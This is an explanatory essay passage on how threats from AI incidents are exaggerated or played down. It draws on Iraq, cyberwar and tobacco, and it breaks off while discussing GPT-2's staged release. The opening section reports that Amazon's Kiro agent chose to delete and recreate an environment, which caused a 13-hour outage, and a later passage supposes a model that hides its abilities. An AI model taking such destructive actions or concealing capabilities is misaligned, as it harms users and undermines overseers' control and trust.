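# Threat inflation and deflation in public debate about AI incidents

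## What counts as exaggerating or playing down a threat

Threat inflation means creating concern about a threat beyond what a disinterested analysis of the evidence would justify. Threat deflation means presenting a threat as smaller or less urgent than such an analysis would find. Political scientists developed the idea of threat inflation mainly to explain how governments win support for wars and military spending. Both terms also apply to the public debate about AI incidents, which are events where an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside the limits set for it. Most of what the public learns about these incidents comes from parties with something to gain or lose, including the company that built the system and the firms that sell protection against it.

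### One outage, two descriptions

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use to track their spending stopped working. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It said the problem began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The story appeared in February 2026, and a day later Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

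The two accounts share most of their facts. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but told the newspaper that its involvement was a "coincidence". The newspaper reported Amazon's point that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and added that the changes had not required a second person's approval. Each side emphasized one of two conditions that together produced the outage. With tighter permissions, Kiro probably could not have deleted anything important, and if Kiro had chosen another fix, the loose permissions would have done no harm that day. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo, a technology news site, agreed that a person could have made the error but noted that this one was not made by a person.

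The dispute went beyond framing on one matter. Employees told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI assistants had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that users were at fault "in both instances" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later public statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two responses are compatible if the earlier incident happened where customers could not see it, but someone who read only the later response would be unlikely to realize there had been another incident.

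One retelling also exaggerated the story. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes Kiro as making "unauthorized changes", but the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them.

### Kaufmann's four tests, and their reversal

Judging whether either description of the outage is an exaggeration or an understatement requires a standard. The usual one comes from Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of studies on the United States after September 11. They define threat inflation as an attempt "by elites" to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify, and they concede that many scholars, including some of their contributors, find the definition imperfect. The reference to elites suits presidents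 and generals but fits AI incidents less well, since a small security firm or a single news story can raise the alarm.

The definition does not require bad faith. Some of the scholars whom Thrall and Cramer survey see deliberate manipulation in the cases they study, others see sincere ideology, and others see the ordinary biases that lead people to believe what suits them. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes the same point with an example from skiing. Someone warns a beginner on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Everything the speaker says may be true, but it leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope.

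More exact criteria come from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq. Kaufmann gives four, any one of which is enough:

1. The claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. The speaker consistently asserts the worst case on factual questions that have little or nothing to do with one another. Disinterested analysis is unlikely to produce such a run, because some of the answers should turn out less alarming than others.
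3. The speaker applies double standards to evidence, accepting weak evidence of danger and rejecting similar evidence against it. One of Kaufmann's targets believed an Iraqi minister's account of why the 1991 Gulf War came about, but not the same minister's denials about weapons, and did not explain the difference.
4. The reasoning is circular. Officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

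An argument about AI would be circular in the same way if it claimed that a model is dangerous because it conceals its abilities, and gave no evidence of the concealment except that a dangerous model would conceal them. Kaufmann contrasts threat inflation with "ordinary conservatism", which presumably means leaning towards caution where the evidence is ambiguous, as when a cautious engineer recommends a second lock on a door.

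Kaufmann wrote only about exaggeration. Reversing his tests to identify deflation is an adaptation without support in his article. Under the reversed tests, a speaker deflates a threat by making claims that fall below the plausible range, by consistently asserting the best case on unrelated questions, by demanding strict proof of harm while accepting thin evidence of safety, or by arguing in a circle that a system's failures are harmless because the system is safe. Declining to name a cause until an investigation is finished does not alone mean that a company is deflating a threat.

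Amazon's account of the December outage shows how the reversed tests work and how much judgement they require. On the first test, a disinterested engineer could reasonably conclude that loose permissions were the main cause, but "not AI", taken literally, is harder to defend if an AI agent chose the deletion. On the second, Amazon stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had inquired about it. Although both look like best-case claims, they are weak evidence of a pattern because a small outage naturally produces few complaints. The size of the outage also doesn't show whether AI contributed to it.

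The third and fourth tests concern how a company attributes successes and failures to its AI tools. Amazon promotes Kiro for the efficiency it brings. If Amazon credits the tool with saving time, consistency requires it to attribute harmful deletions partly to the tool as well. Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is the right sort of evidence, but its value depends on how the company counts mistakes. A company that classified every failure of an AI tool as user error, because it considered the tool reliable, would record no AI errors and could then cite that record as proof of reliability.

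Nothing public shows that Amazon counts in this way, but a later episode raises the question. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal documents for a meeting that Amazon held in March 2026 after further outages. The documents at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake in the draft or removed an awkward finding, and outsiders cannot tell which.

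### Securitization: what a warning does

Other researchers study what happens after someone calls something a danger. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal rules. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they rejected the view that security is objectively given and studied how issues come to count as urgent and existential threats, sometimes with excessive responses that escape legal and political control.

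E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the steps of securitization with a speech by the French president François Hollande after the Paris attacks of November 2015. A speaker with enough standing first declares that a threat exists; Hollande said that France was at war. The speaker identifies what is said to be threatened, called the referent object, which in this speech was France and then "the whole world". The speaker also argues that there is no turning back and proposes a way out that breaks with routine, here border controls and a state of emergency. The issue is securitized if the audience accepts both the threat and the remedy; otherwise, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Hollande succeeded, and France stepped up its air strikes in Syria and gave its security forces controversial powers at home.

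The theory is weak on how to recognise acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, finds the criteria vague and notes that a speaker may face several audiences at once. In 2003 Tony Blair won Parliament's approval for the invasion of Iraq without the support of public opinion, so whether he had persuaded "the audience" depends on which audience matters.

Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* describes a scale with three levels. At the bottom are issues that attract little political or media attention and that people settle by consensus and technical means. Politicized issues, in the middle, draw close scrutiny and competing proposals. Securitized issues are at the top, a level most issues never reach. When Amazon called the Kiro outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", it placed the event at the bottom,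 among technical faults. The employees who spoke to the press wanted it in the middle, as a reason to debate how fast the company was handing work to AI agents, and nobody tried to securitize it.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats narratives of existential risk as securitizing moves that mobilise political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, gives a reason why some of these moves succeed more easily than others. It argues that people judge familiar technology by their own experience, which competes with abstract claims of a threat, and that they resist such claims less when they have no experience to compare them with. By this reasoning, a broken spending tracker would be hard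 to present as a security threat, because its users know how much losing it affected them.

The exceptional measure can also be a loosening of the rules. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some organisations concerned with AI safety invoke an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to set their own limits on acceptable risk, which democratic institutions should decide. This leads, they say, to faster military adoption of AI under weaker safety standards than those engineers developed for nuclear power during the Cold War.

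Calling a warning threat inflation means that it overstates the danger, while calling it securitization describes its effect on an audience. An accurate warning can therefore securitize an issue, and an exaggerated one can fail to. An E-IR chapter states that scholars who study the securitization of the Islamic State group do not dispute that the group existed or that it organised attacks. The chapter departs somewhat from this approach when it calls the politics of terrorism "threat magnification", on the ground that groups such as the IRA caused more deaths in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. That is a judgement about the size of a threat, and it requires a standard for measuring threats, which securitization theory sets aside.

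### Whether anyone can hold the yardstick

The most serious objection to the idea of threat inflation is that nobody can supply the disinterested analysis it depends on. Thrall and Cramer attribute this objection to realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power among states. Realists argue that leaders cannot know a rival's intentions and so prepare for the worst, and that what later looks like inflation was at the time a disagreement about probabilities. One summary of the political scientist Ronald Krebs's view is that where the plausible ends is "most often unknowable". Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) quotes Krebs at length on a related point about audiences, that after September 11 Americans attended to what was possible and no longer to what was probable. If a shock can change how a whole public judges threats,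 it can presumably do the same to experts.

The difficulty is, if anything, greater with AI. A model released last month has almost no record from which to estimate how often a given failure occurs. Many of the people best able to judge the model work for the company that made it, compete with that company, or are known for criticising it.

The objection is partly right. Kaufmann's first test requires some idea of the plausible range, and for a new kind of threat that range may be so wide that almost any claim falls inside it. The test will then miss some exaggeration, which is acceptable in a test used to support an accusation. The other three tests do not depend on the size of the threat. Readers can find a run of worst cases, a standard of evidence that shifts with the conclusion, or a circular argument by checking what a speaker has said and cited. For example, someone who does not know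 how often avalanches occur in New Hampshire can still notice that the warning gave no frequency.

The tests don't always rely on hindsight, either. Kaufmann argues that the information needed to debunk nearly all of the administration's claims about Iraq was available before the war, inside and outside the government. In an AI incident, however, the decisive evidence may be logs that only the company holds, and even a careful reader may then be unable to tell whether someone exaggerated or played down the threat.

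The tests are based on patterns of argument, so they identify badly supported claims, some of which may turn out to be true. For example, an official who uses circular reasoning to argue that a system is dangerous may still be right about the danger.

### Who gains from what

Interests help explain these patterns. The Cato Institute draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who compared politics to a street fight with a crowd looking on. The side content with the status quo tries to keep the fight small, while the side that wants change tries to draw the crowd in, often by warning of danger. There are exceptions. Security agencies that depend on an existing threat keep warning of it to defend what they have, and exporters may play a threat down when the response to it would close their markets.

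The chapter also predicts that governments will tend to overreact to a threat when the response would benefit a few people greatly and cost everyone else a little, and to do too little when it would cost a few people greatly and benefit everyone a little. When costs and benefits both fall on organised groups, the groups will oppose each other, and the public will get a more balanced picture. Safety rules impose heavy costs on a few labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, so by this reasoning they favour threat deflation. Security software enriches the vendor at a modest cost to each customer, which favours threat inflation.

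The table applies the same reasoning to the parties that usually describe AI incidents. Its entries are inferred from each party's position and do not show that any party acts on its incentive.

| Party | Possible gain from inflation | Possible gain from deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Publicity for a product that sounds powerful; rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow (regulatory capture) | Sales; less exposure to lawsuits and new regulation |
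| Vendors | Demand for protection | Cover for an attack that their own product missed |
| Critics | A wider audience; a stronger case for restraining the companies | Less credence for extreme warnings that double as advertising (criti-hype); more attention to the harms they study |
| Campaigners | Members, donations and urgency for a law they want | Defeat of a law they oppose; less competition from rival causes |
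| Journalists | A bigger story | Continued access to company sources; credit for debunking a scare |
| Officials | Larger budgets and wider powers | Less blame for what they failed to prevent; protection for an industry they want to grow |

Most of these parties can gain from either exaggerating or playing down a threat, so knowing that a speaker has an interest does not reveal which way the speaker will lean, let alone whether the claim is false. Cathedral and Anthropic both had commercial reasons for their conflicting claims in October 2026. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, called its entry into Anthropic's business systems a wake-up call for American companies, and Anthropic accused it of overstating the implications, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

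A month later, Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported for Newsweek on the findings of another security firm, Alt Security, days after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The headline is broader than the article supports. The flaws were in software that other companies, including Amazon, had built around an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. The flaws do seem to have been real, however. Alt Security said that developers had already released fixes for the five it had made public, but that many of the dozens it had disclosed privately were still unfixed.

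## Iraq, cyberwar and tobacco: the cases behind the theory

Three older disputes have shaped how researchers think about threat inflation and deflation: the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, the warnings of cyberwar around 2010, and the tobacco industry's long effort to play down the harm of smoking. It is often too early to say who exaggerated a recent AI incident, but later events or leaked documents have settled much of these older disputes.

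### Iraq: four claims and the evidence against them

According to Kaufmann, the administration of George W. Bush made four main claims about Iraq between the summer of 2002 and the invasion in March 2003. It said that Saddam Hussein was too reckless to be deterred by the threat of retaliation, that he was working with al-Qaeda and had helped with the September 11 attacks, that he would soon have nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. The evidence against some of these claims was stronger than the evidence against others, which matters to anyone who wants to use the case as a model.

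Until 2002 most American experts thought that the United States could deter Hussein, and some members of the administration had said so. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because doing so would lead to the country's destruction. US intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that an unprovoked Iraqi attack with such weapons was unlikely. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst, helped the administration with a book that persuaded many moderates and liberals. Pollack inferred from seven decisions made between 1974 and 1993 that Hussein was reckless. Kaufmann examined all seven and found that none strongly supported the inference. For example, Pollack called the 1980 invasion of Iran a colossal miscalculation, but most of the major powers had also underestimated Iran.

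The supposed link to September 11 rested on a reported meeting in Prague between Mohammed Atta, who flew the first plane into the World Trade Center, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The only source was a Czech informant whom Czech intelligence did not consider credible, and the FBI and the CIA concluded that the meeting never happened. Vice President Dick Cheney still described the report as credible on television in September 2002. Officials also pointed to Ansar al-Islam, a militant group in northern Iraq that may have had ties to al-Qaeda. But its founders wanted to overthrow Hussein, and it operated in an area that Baghdad did not control.

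The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and four months of renewed inspections before the invasion found no sign of a revival. The administration's main new evidence was an order for aluminium tubes, which officials said suited only centrifuges for enriching uranium. Government analysts had already rejected that claim. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment, and their coatings suited rockets. The administration also said Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but the documents behind the story were forgeries, and one carried the name of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier.

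It was harder to judge whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It had owned them before 1991, had obstructed inspectors for years, and could hide a laboratory much more easily than an enrichment plant. Many experts thought before the war that it might well have active programmes. Officials inflated the threat by claiming certainty. If they had said only that Iraq probably had such weapons, they would have been wrong but would not have inflated the threat. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reported that it lacked reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons, yet Bush said as fact that Iraq had them. Ten days into the war, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said of the weapons, "we know where they are".

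The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" helped inflate the threat from Iraq. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) point out that it grouped nuclear weapons, a grave but unlikely danger, with chemical and biological weapons, a more likely but far smaller one, which let officials shift from one to the other.

### Why public debate did not correct the claims

In late 2002, polls found that 70 to 90 per cent of Americans believed Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October. By Kaufmann's count, none of them questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat.

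Kaufmann gives five reasons. The least obvious one draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that majority voting cannot reliably produce a single "will of the majority" when people choose among three or more policies and judge them by more than one value. A faction that keeps losing on one question can therefore try to win on another. In an invented example, 60 of 100 voters think containment of Iraq is working and 40 want war. The 40 change the question to whether Iraq might attack American cities, and 25 of the 60 fear such an attack enough to support an invasion. War now has 65 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about whether containment kept Iraq from attacking its neighbours. Actual support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

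The White House also controlled which intelligence the public saw. Shortly before Congress voted to authorise force, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's view that the aluminium tubes were not for nuclear use. Officials quoted a defector, the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, on how Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

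The authority of the presidency gave official claims more weight than better-supported criticism. When IAEA inspectors found nothing, Cheney replied that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq, although its record was better than that of its more alarmist critics. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52 per cent to 36. Officials could also use the press to make their claims more credible. Brito and Watkins describe how anonymous officials gave the New York Times the story of the tubes, and how Cheney cited the article on television the morning it appeared.

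The other two reasons are the shock of September 11 and the weakness of the institutions that might have challenged the case for war. Democrats were divided over the war, and reporters relied heavily on officials. In two weeks of television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources quoted on Iraq were American officials, and 4 per cent were Americans who expressed doubt.

Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, disagree about how much the shock of the attacks explains. Krebs thinks that the administration's success had little to do with the powers of the presidency. He argues that the attacks had left opponents without a reply that the public would accept. The supposed link between Hussein and al-Qaeda weakened the argument that he could be deterred, and the forecast of an easy war suggested that the country could fight him and al-Qaeda at the same time. Many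 Democrats therefore kept quiet even though they were not persuaded. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who quotes Krebs's side of the exchange in a Duck of Minerva post, found most of this convincing but saw a risk of circular reasoning if the opposition's failure is taken as proof that it could not have succeeded. Better organisation or more emotional arguments might have changed the result.

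Neither explanation fully fits the polls that Kaufmann reports. Support for an invasion stood at 74 per cent in November 2001, before any campaign for one, and then fell steadily until the administration began its campaign the following August. The shock explains the high starting point better than the power of the presidency does, but it can't by itself explain why support recovered a year later. On Kaufmann's account, similar failures could happen at any time, because four of his five factors are lasting features of American politics, while Krebs's argument implies that the risk is greatest after a disaster.

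Whatever the cause, the errors lasted. A year after the invasion, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, although searches had found none.

### Warnings of cyberwar

Brito and Watkins wrote about Iraq because they thought Washington was repeating the mistake of inflating a threat, this time with the internet. Both worked at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which favours free markets and light regulation, so they also had a position to defend. They mainly complained that the public could not check the warnings.

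Brito and Watkins criticized a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission wrote that the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace and that the government should regulate cyberspace. Its evidence included cases of espionage and the "hundreds of thousands" of daily probes of Defense Department computers by outsiders. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. Officials' figures for probes of government and military networks ranged from thousands a day to 360 million, which suggests that they were not all counting the same thing.

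The other target was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. They imagined a foreign state causing refinery fires, chlorine leaks, train crashes and a national blackout within fifteen minutes, killing thousands of people, and assured readers that "These are not hypotheticals." Most of the evidence readers could check concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding but cannot derail a train. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that three investigations traced to soot and dust on the power lines' insulators. To explain why nobody had seen anything worse, they suggested that Russia was probably saving its best weapons for a real war. That may have been true, but it made their claim impossible to disprove, because even the absence of attacks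 could be taken as confirming the threat.

Brito and Watkins also saw a "cyber-industrial complex" forming, in which contractors want sales, agencies want budgets and politicians want jobs for their districts. They compared it to the military-industrial complex that President Eisenhower warned of in 1961, and cited the B-70 bomber as a precedent. After Eisenhower cut the bomber's funding, politicians warned that the cut endangered the country's survival, and the administration roughly doubled the budget just before the 1960 election. The Air Force's chief of staff had already told the Senate that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in bombers. Seventy of the 96 senators had a major part of the programme in their states. In the cyber debate, Brito and Watkins pointed to Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, who was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton,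 a large government contractor, when he warned that the country would lose a cyberwar. Two senators used his warning to open a newspaper article supporting their cybersecurity bill.

The one piece of evidence Brito and Watkins did accept was Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It had disrupted centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and anyone with the skill could examine its code. They took it as proof that an attack on industrial machinery was possible, but not as evidence of how likely anyone was to use such a weapon against a power grid.

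In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), a Mercatus working paper, the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared cyber-doom scenarios with past blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People seldom panicked in those cases, and societies were much harder to paralyse than military planners had expected. Lawson, who also analysed claims about AI in 2026, concluded that governments should worry less about sudden collapse and put more effort into resilience, including people's ability to organise repairs locally.

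Three forms of securitization in cybersecurity, described by Hansen and Nissenbaum in 2009, may help explain why the warnings found an audience despite such thin evidence. Hypersecuritization links many severe threats into one chain of almost instant disasters, as Clarke and Knake did. Barry Buzan's original definition of the term included a tendency to exaggerate, which Hansen and Nissenbaum removed because securitization theory does not measure threats. Everyday security practices connect the disaster to familiar things, such as credit card fraud, and enlist ordinary users in protecting the network while also treating them as a weak point in it. Technification presents the issue as a technical matter for experts rather than a political one, so people who can't follow the technical argument have to decide whom to trust.

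"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" describes three ways people present cyber threats as security threats, and finds all three in the reaction to the 2007 attack on Estonia: comparing the threat to war or disaster, linking it to daily life, and relying on technical experts. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers brought down the websites of parliament, government agencies, news media and the country's two largest banks. One official called it a kind of terrorism, and the New York Times wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. People could not use online banking or read the news, and computer experts reported that the attack came from machines in about 50 countries. The effort to present the attack as a security threat partly succeeded. NATO sent specialists and later supported a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, but it did not treat the attack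 as military action. Nobody could trace the attack to the Russian state, and the Daily Mail remarked that no one in Estonia had died.

Brito and Watkins soon met resistance from within computer security. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, concedes that Clarke's book contained errors and had a somewhat hysterical tone, and that large contractors often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But it says that researchers had been discussing those problems long before the contractors arrived, and that neither a company's wish to profit from a danger nor the government's habit of classifying too much makes the danger unreal. On the doorknob comparison, it replies that someone whose door strangers try thousands of times a day probably lives in a bad neighbourhood.

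The post's most interesting argument is that an adversary may be able to cause on purpose what can happen by accident. Its example is the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Clarke and Knake had wrongly suggested that a computer worm helped cause the blackout, but it did show that a fault could spread across the grid. This is a sound argument for possibility, which Stuxnet also established, but an attacker would still have to find the right fault and trigger it at the right moment. The post is less convincing when it proposes that the public rely on security experts to assess the risk, as governments rely on intelligence professionals to assess foreign spies, because Iraq had recently shown how an expert assessment can change on its way to the public.

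### What happened next

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, took control of operators' screens and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A second attack a year later left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both. Clarke and Knake were right that a state could attack a power grid this way, but so far the damage has been smaller than they warned. Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand, much as one would expect from Lawson's history of earlier disasters.

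NotPetya fits the sceptics' picture less well. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released this malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world within hours. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. This was the kind of instant, international chain of failures that hypersecuritization describes, although it caused losses of data and money rather than physical disasters such as train crashes.

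In the scenarios of 2010, hostile states attacked pipelines, trains and power stations. Much of the harm to people has come from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Criminals have used it against American hospitals, and *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that these attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Such deaths are hard to identify individually because the patients were already ill. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

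Events have also partly tested two of Clarke and Knake's less checkable claims. They wrote that China had planted "logic bombs", hidden programs that an attacker can trigger later, in American infrastructure, which nobody has publicly shown. But in February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to cause disruption, and published technical details that network owners could use to check their own systems. This comes closer to what Brito and Watkins had asked for. The secret arsenal that Clarke and Knake attributed to Russia has not appeared. Russian hackers disabled a satellite internet service on the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia did far more damage to the power grid with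 missiles and drones. NATO forces were not fighting, so Clarke and Knake could reply that Russia is still holding its arsenal back.

Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, sort the later events in a similar way. They think the Ukrainian grid attacks and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank match the old warnings. They also think earlier speculation had not considered the mix of hacking and social media manipulation around the 2016 American election. On the whole, the sceptics of 2011 judged the evidence of their time fairly. They did not offer a forecast, and someone who read their work as one would have been badly prepared for 2017.

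In their account of technification, Hansen and Nissenbaum were mainly concerned that expert authority would make inflated threats more believable. Lacy and Prince add that the same authority lets experts define what counts as safe, and people may then overlook dangers the experts left out.

### Tobacco and the funding of doubt

The American tobacco companies used scientific authority in this way for decades. By the end of 1953, studies of patients in Britain and the United States had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. The heads of the largest companies met in New York that December and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. A few weeks later they ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung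 cancer and promised money for research.

The tobacco companies kept the promise. The organisation they founded, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for a good deal of competent science, much of it on other possible causes of disease. This allowed the companies to say for years that the question was open and needed more study. They only had to keep enough people unsure, not show that cigarettes were safe. One of the companies, Brown & Williamson, stated in a 1969 document that "doubt is our product". By Kaufmann's reversed tests, the companies applied a double standard to evidence.

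Passive smoking made the dispute over tobacco more serious, because the industry could not argue that people who breathed other people's smoke had chosen the risk. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that passive smoking caused lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. Review articles, which summarise the research for doctors and officials, still disagreed, and Barnes and Bero (1998) looked for the reason in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*.

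Barnes and Bero collected 106 English-language reviews from 1980 to 1995, using two medical databases and a collection of conference papers. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

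| Authors | Passive smoking harmful | Passive smoking not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 2 | 29 |
| Not known to be affiliated | 65 | 10 |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 among industry-affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 among the others, a ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, the ratio was still 88. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 16 to 476, mainly because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion, but even a ratio of 16 is a very strong association.

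Affiliation was also the only one of these factors associated with the conclusion. A reader who tried to identify the slanted reviews by their general quality would therefore have had little success, which is a problem for any method that relies on close reading and ignores who is speaking.

The study does not show how the association arose. The industry may have changed some authors' minds, or it may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. The effect on the literature would be much the same. Affiliation also does not show that a review was wrong. Ten reviews without known industry ties also found no harm, and their authors may have been honestly mistaken. The evidence against all 39 came from research on people exposed to smoke. Researchers have found milder effects of sponsorship in studies of medicines.

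### Applying the cases to AI

Iraq's nuclear programme was not changing much. Inspectors could confirm in 2003 that what their predecessors had dismantled by 1992 was still out of use, and a claim about the programme that was false in September 2002 was still false in March 2003. A warning about what AI models can do, however, may go beyond the evidence at the time and be accurate six months later, so any assessment of it needs to state the date it applies to.

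The Iraq case applies more directly to control of information. A lab chooses which test results and caveats to publish, as the White House did with its intelligence. Once a model is on sale, though, rivals and outside researchers can test it, whereas few people could check the intelligence on Iraq, so the resemblance is closest for models that a lab has not released. The case can't be used to estimate how often alarming claims are false. Kaufmann cautions against predicting from a single example, and this one became famous because the threat was not there.

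The cyberwar debate shows the limits of waiting for proof. Brito and Watkins asked for evidence that the public could check. That is a reasonable condition for believing a specific claim, but requiring it before taking any action becomes riskier the faster a technology changes. More than five years passed between Clarke and Knake's book and the first Ukrainian blackout, which was enough time to improve defences. AI may leave less time. This favours early, inexpensive measures that would be useful even if the warning proved exaggerated, such as backups and manual controls, while expensive or irreversible measures can reasonably wait for better evidence. Lawson's reassuring history also depends on people being able to step in when machines fail, which may become harder if organisations give more of their work to AI and stop practising it themselves.

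The tobacco case is a good reason to ask who paid for a reassuring finding, but it can mislead about AI in two ways. Cigarettes stayed roughly the same for decades while studies of smokers accumulated, so the companies' doubts became steadily harder to defend. A lab may replace an AI model before anyone has finished a long study of its effects, so a company that calls the evidence incomplete may be right. The cigarette makers also had reason only to reassure people, whereas AI labs publish alarming findings about their own models, which may be damaging admissions, good publicity or both. Lab funding would therefore predict a study's conclusion much less reliably than industry ties predicted the conclusions of the reviews of passive smoking.

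## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A lab that refuses to release its own model makes a strong claim about the model's danger and attracts a great deal of attention. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics called both decisions publicity. Jack Clark, who defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

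### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several paragraphs and in plausible English. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It therefore published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

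In May 2019, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came first, one with 774 million followed in August, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between stages as time to analyse risks and benefits. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI reasoned, as quoted by VentureBeat, that it could use what it learned from a smaller model when deciding about a larger one. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a partner's findings, could still change its mind about releasing the full model.

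Meanwhile, other researchers were rebuilding GPT-2, and several fully or partly succeeded. One, Connor Leahy, promised to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, then dropped the plan after talking to the company. Two Brown University graduates released a full-size copy in August, so OpenAI's withholding of the model delayed public access to a full-size version by about six months.

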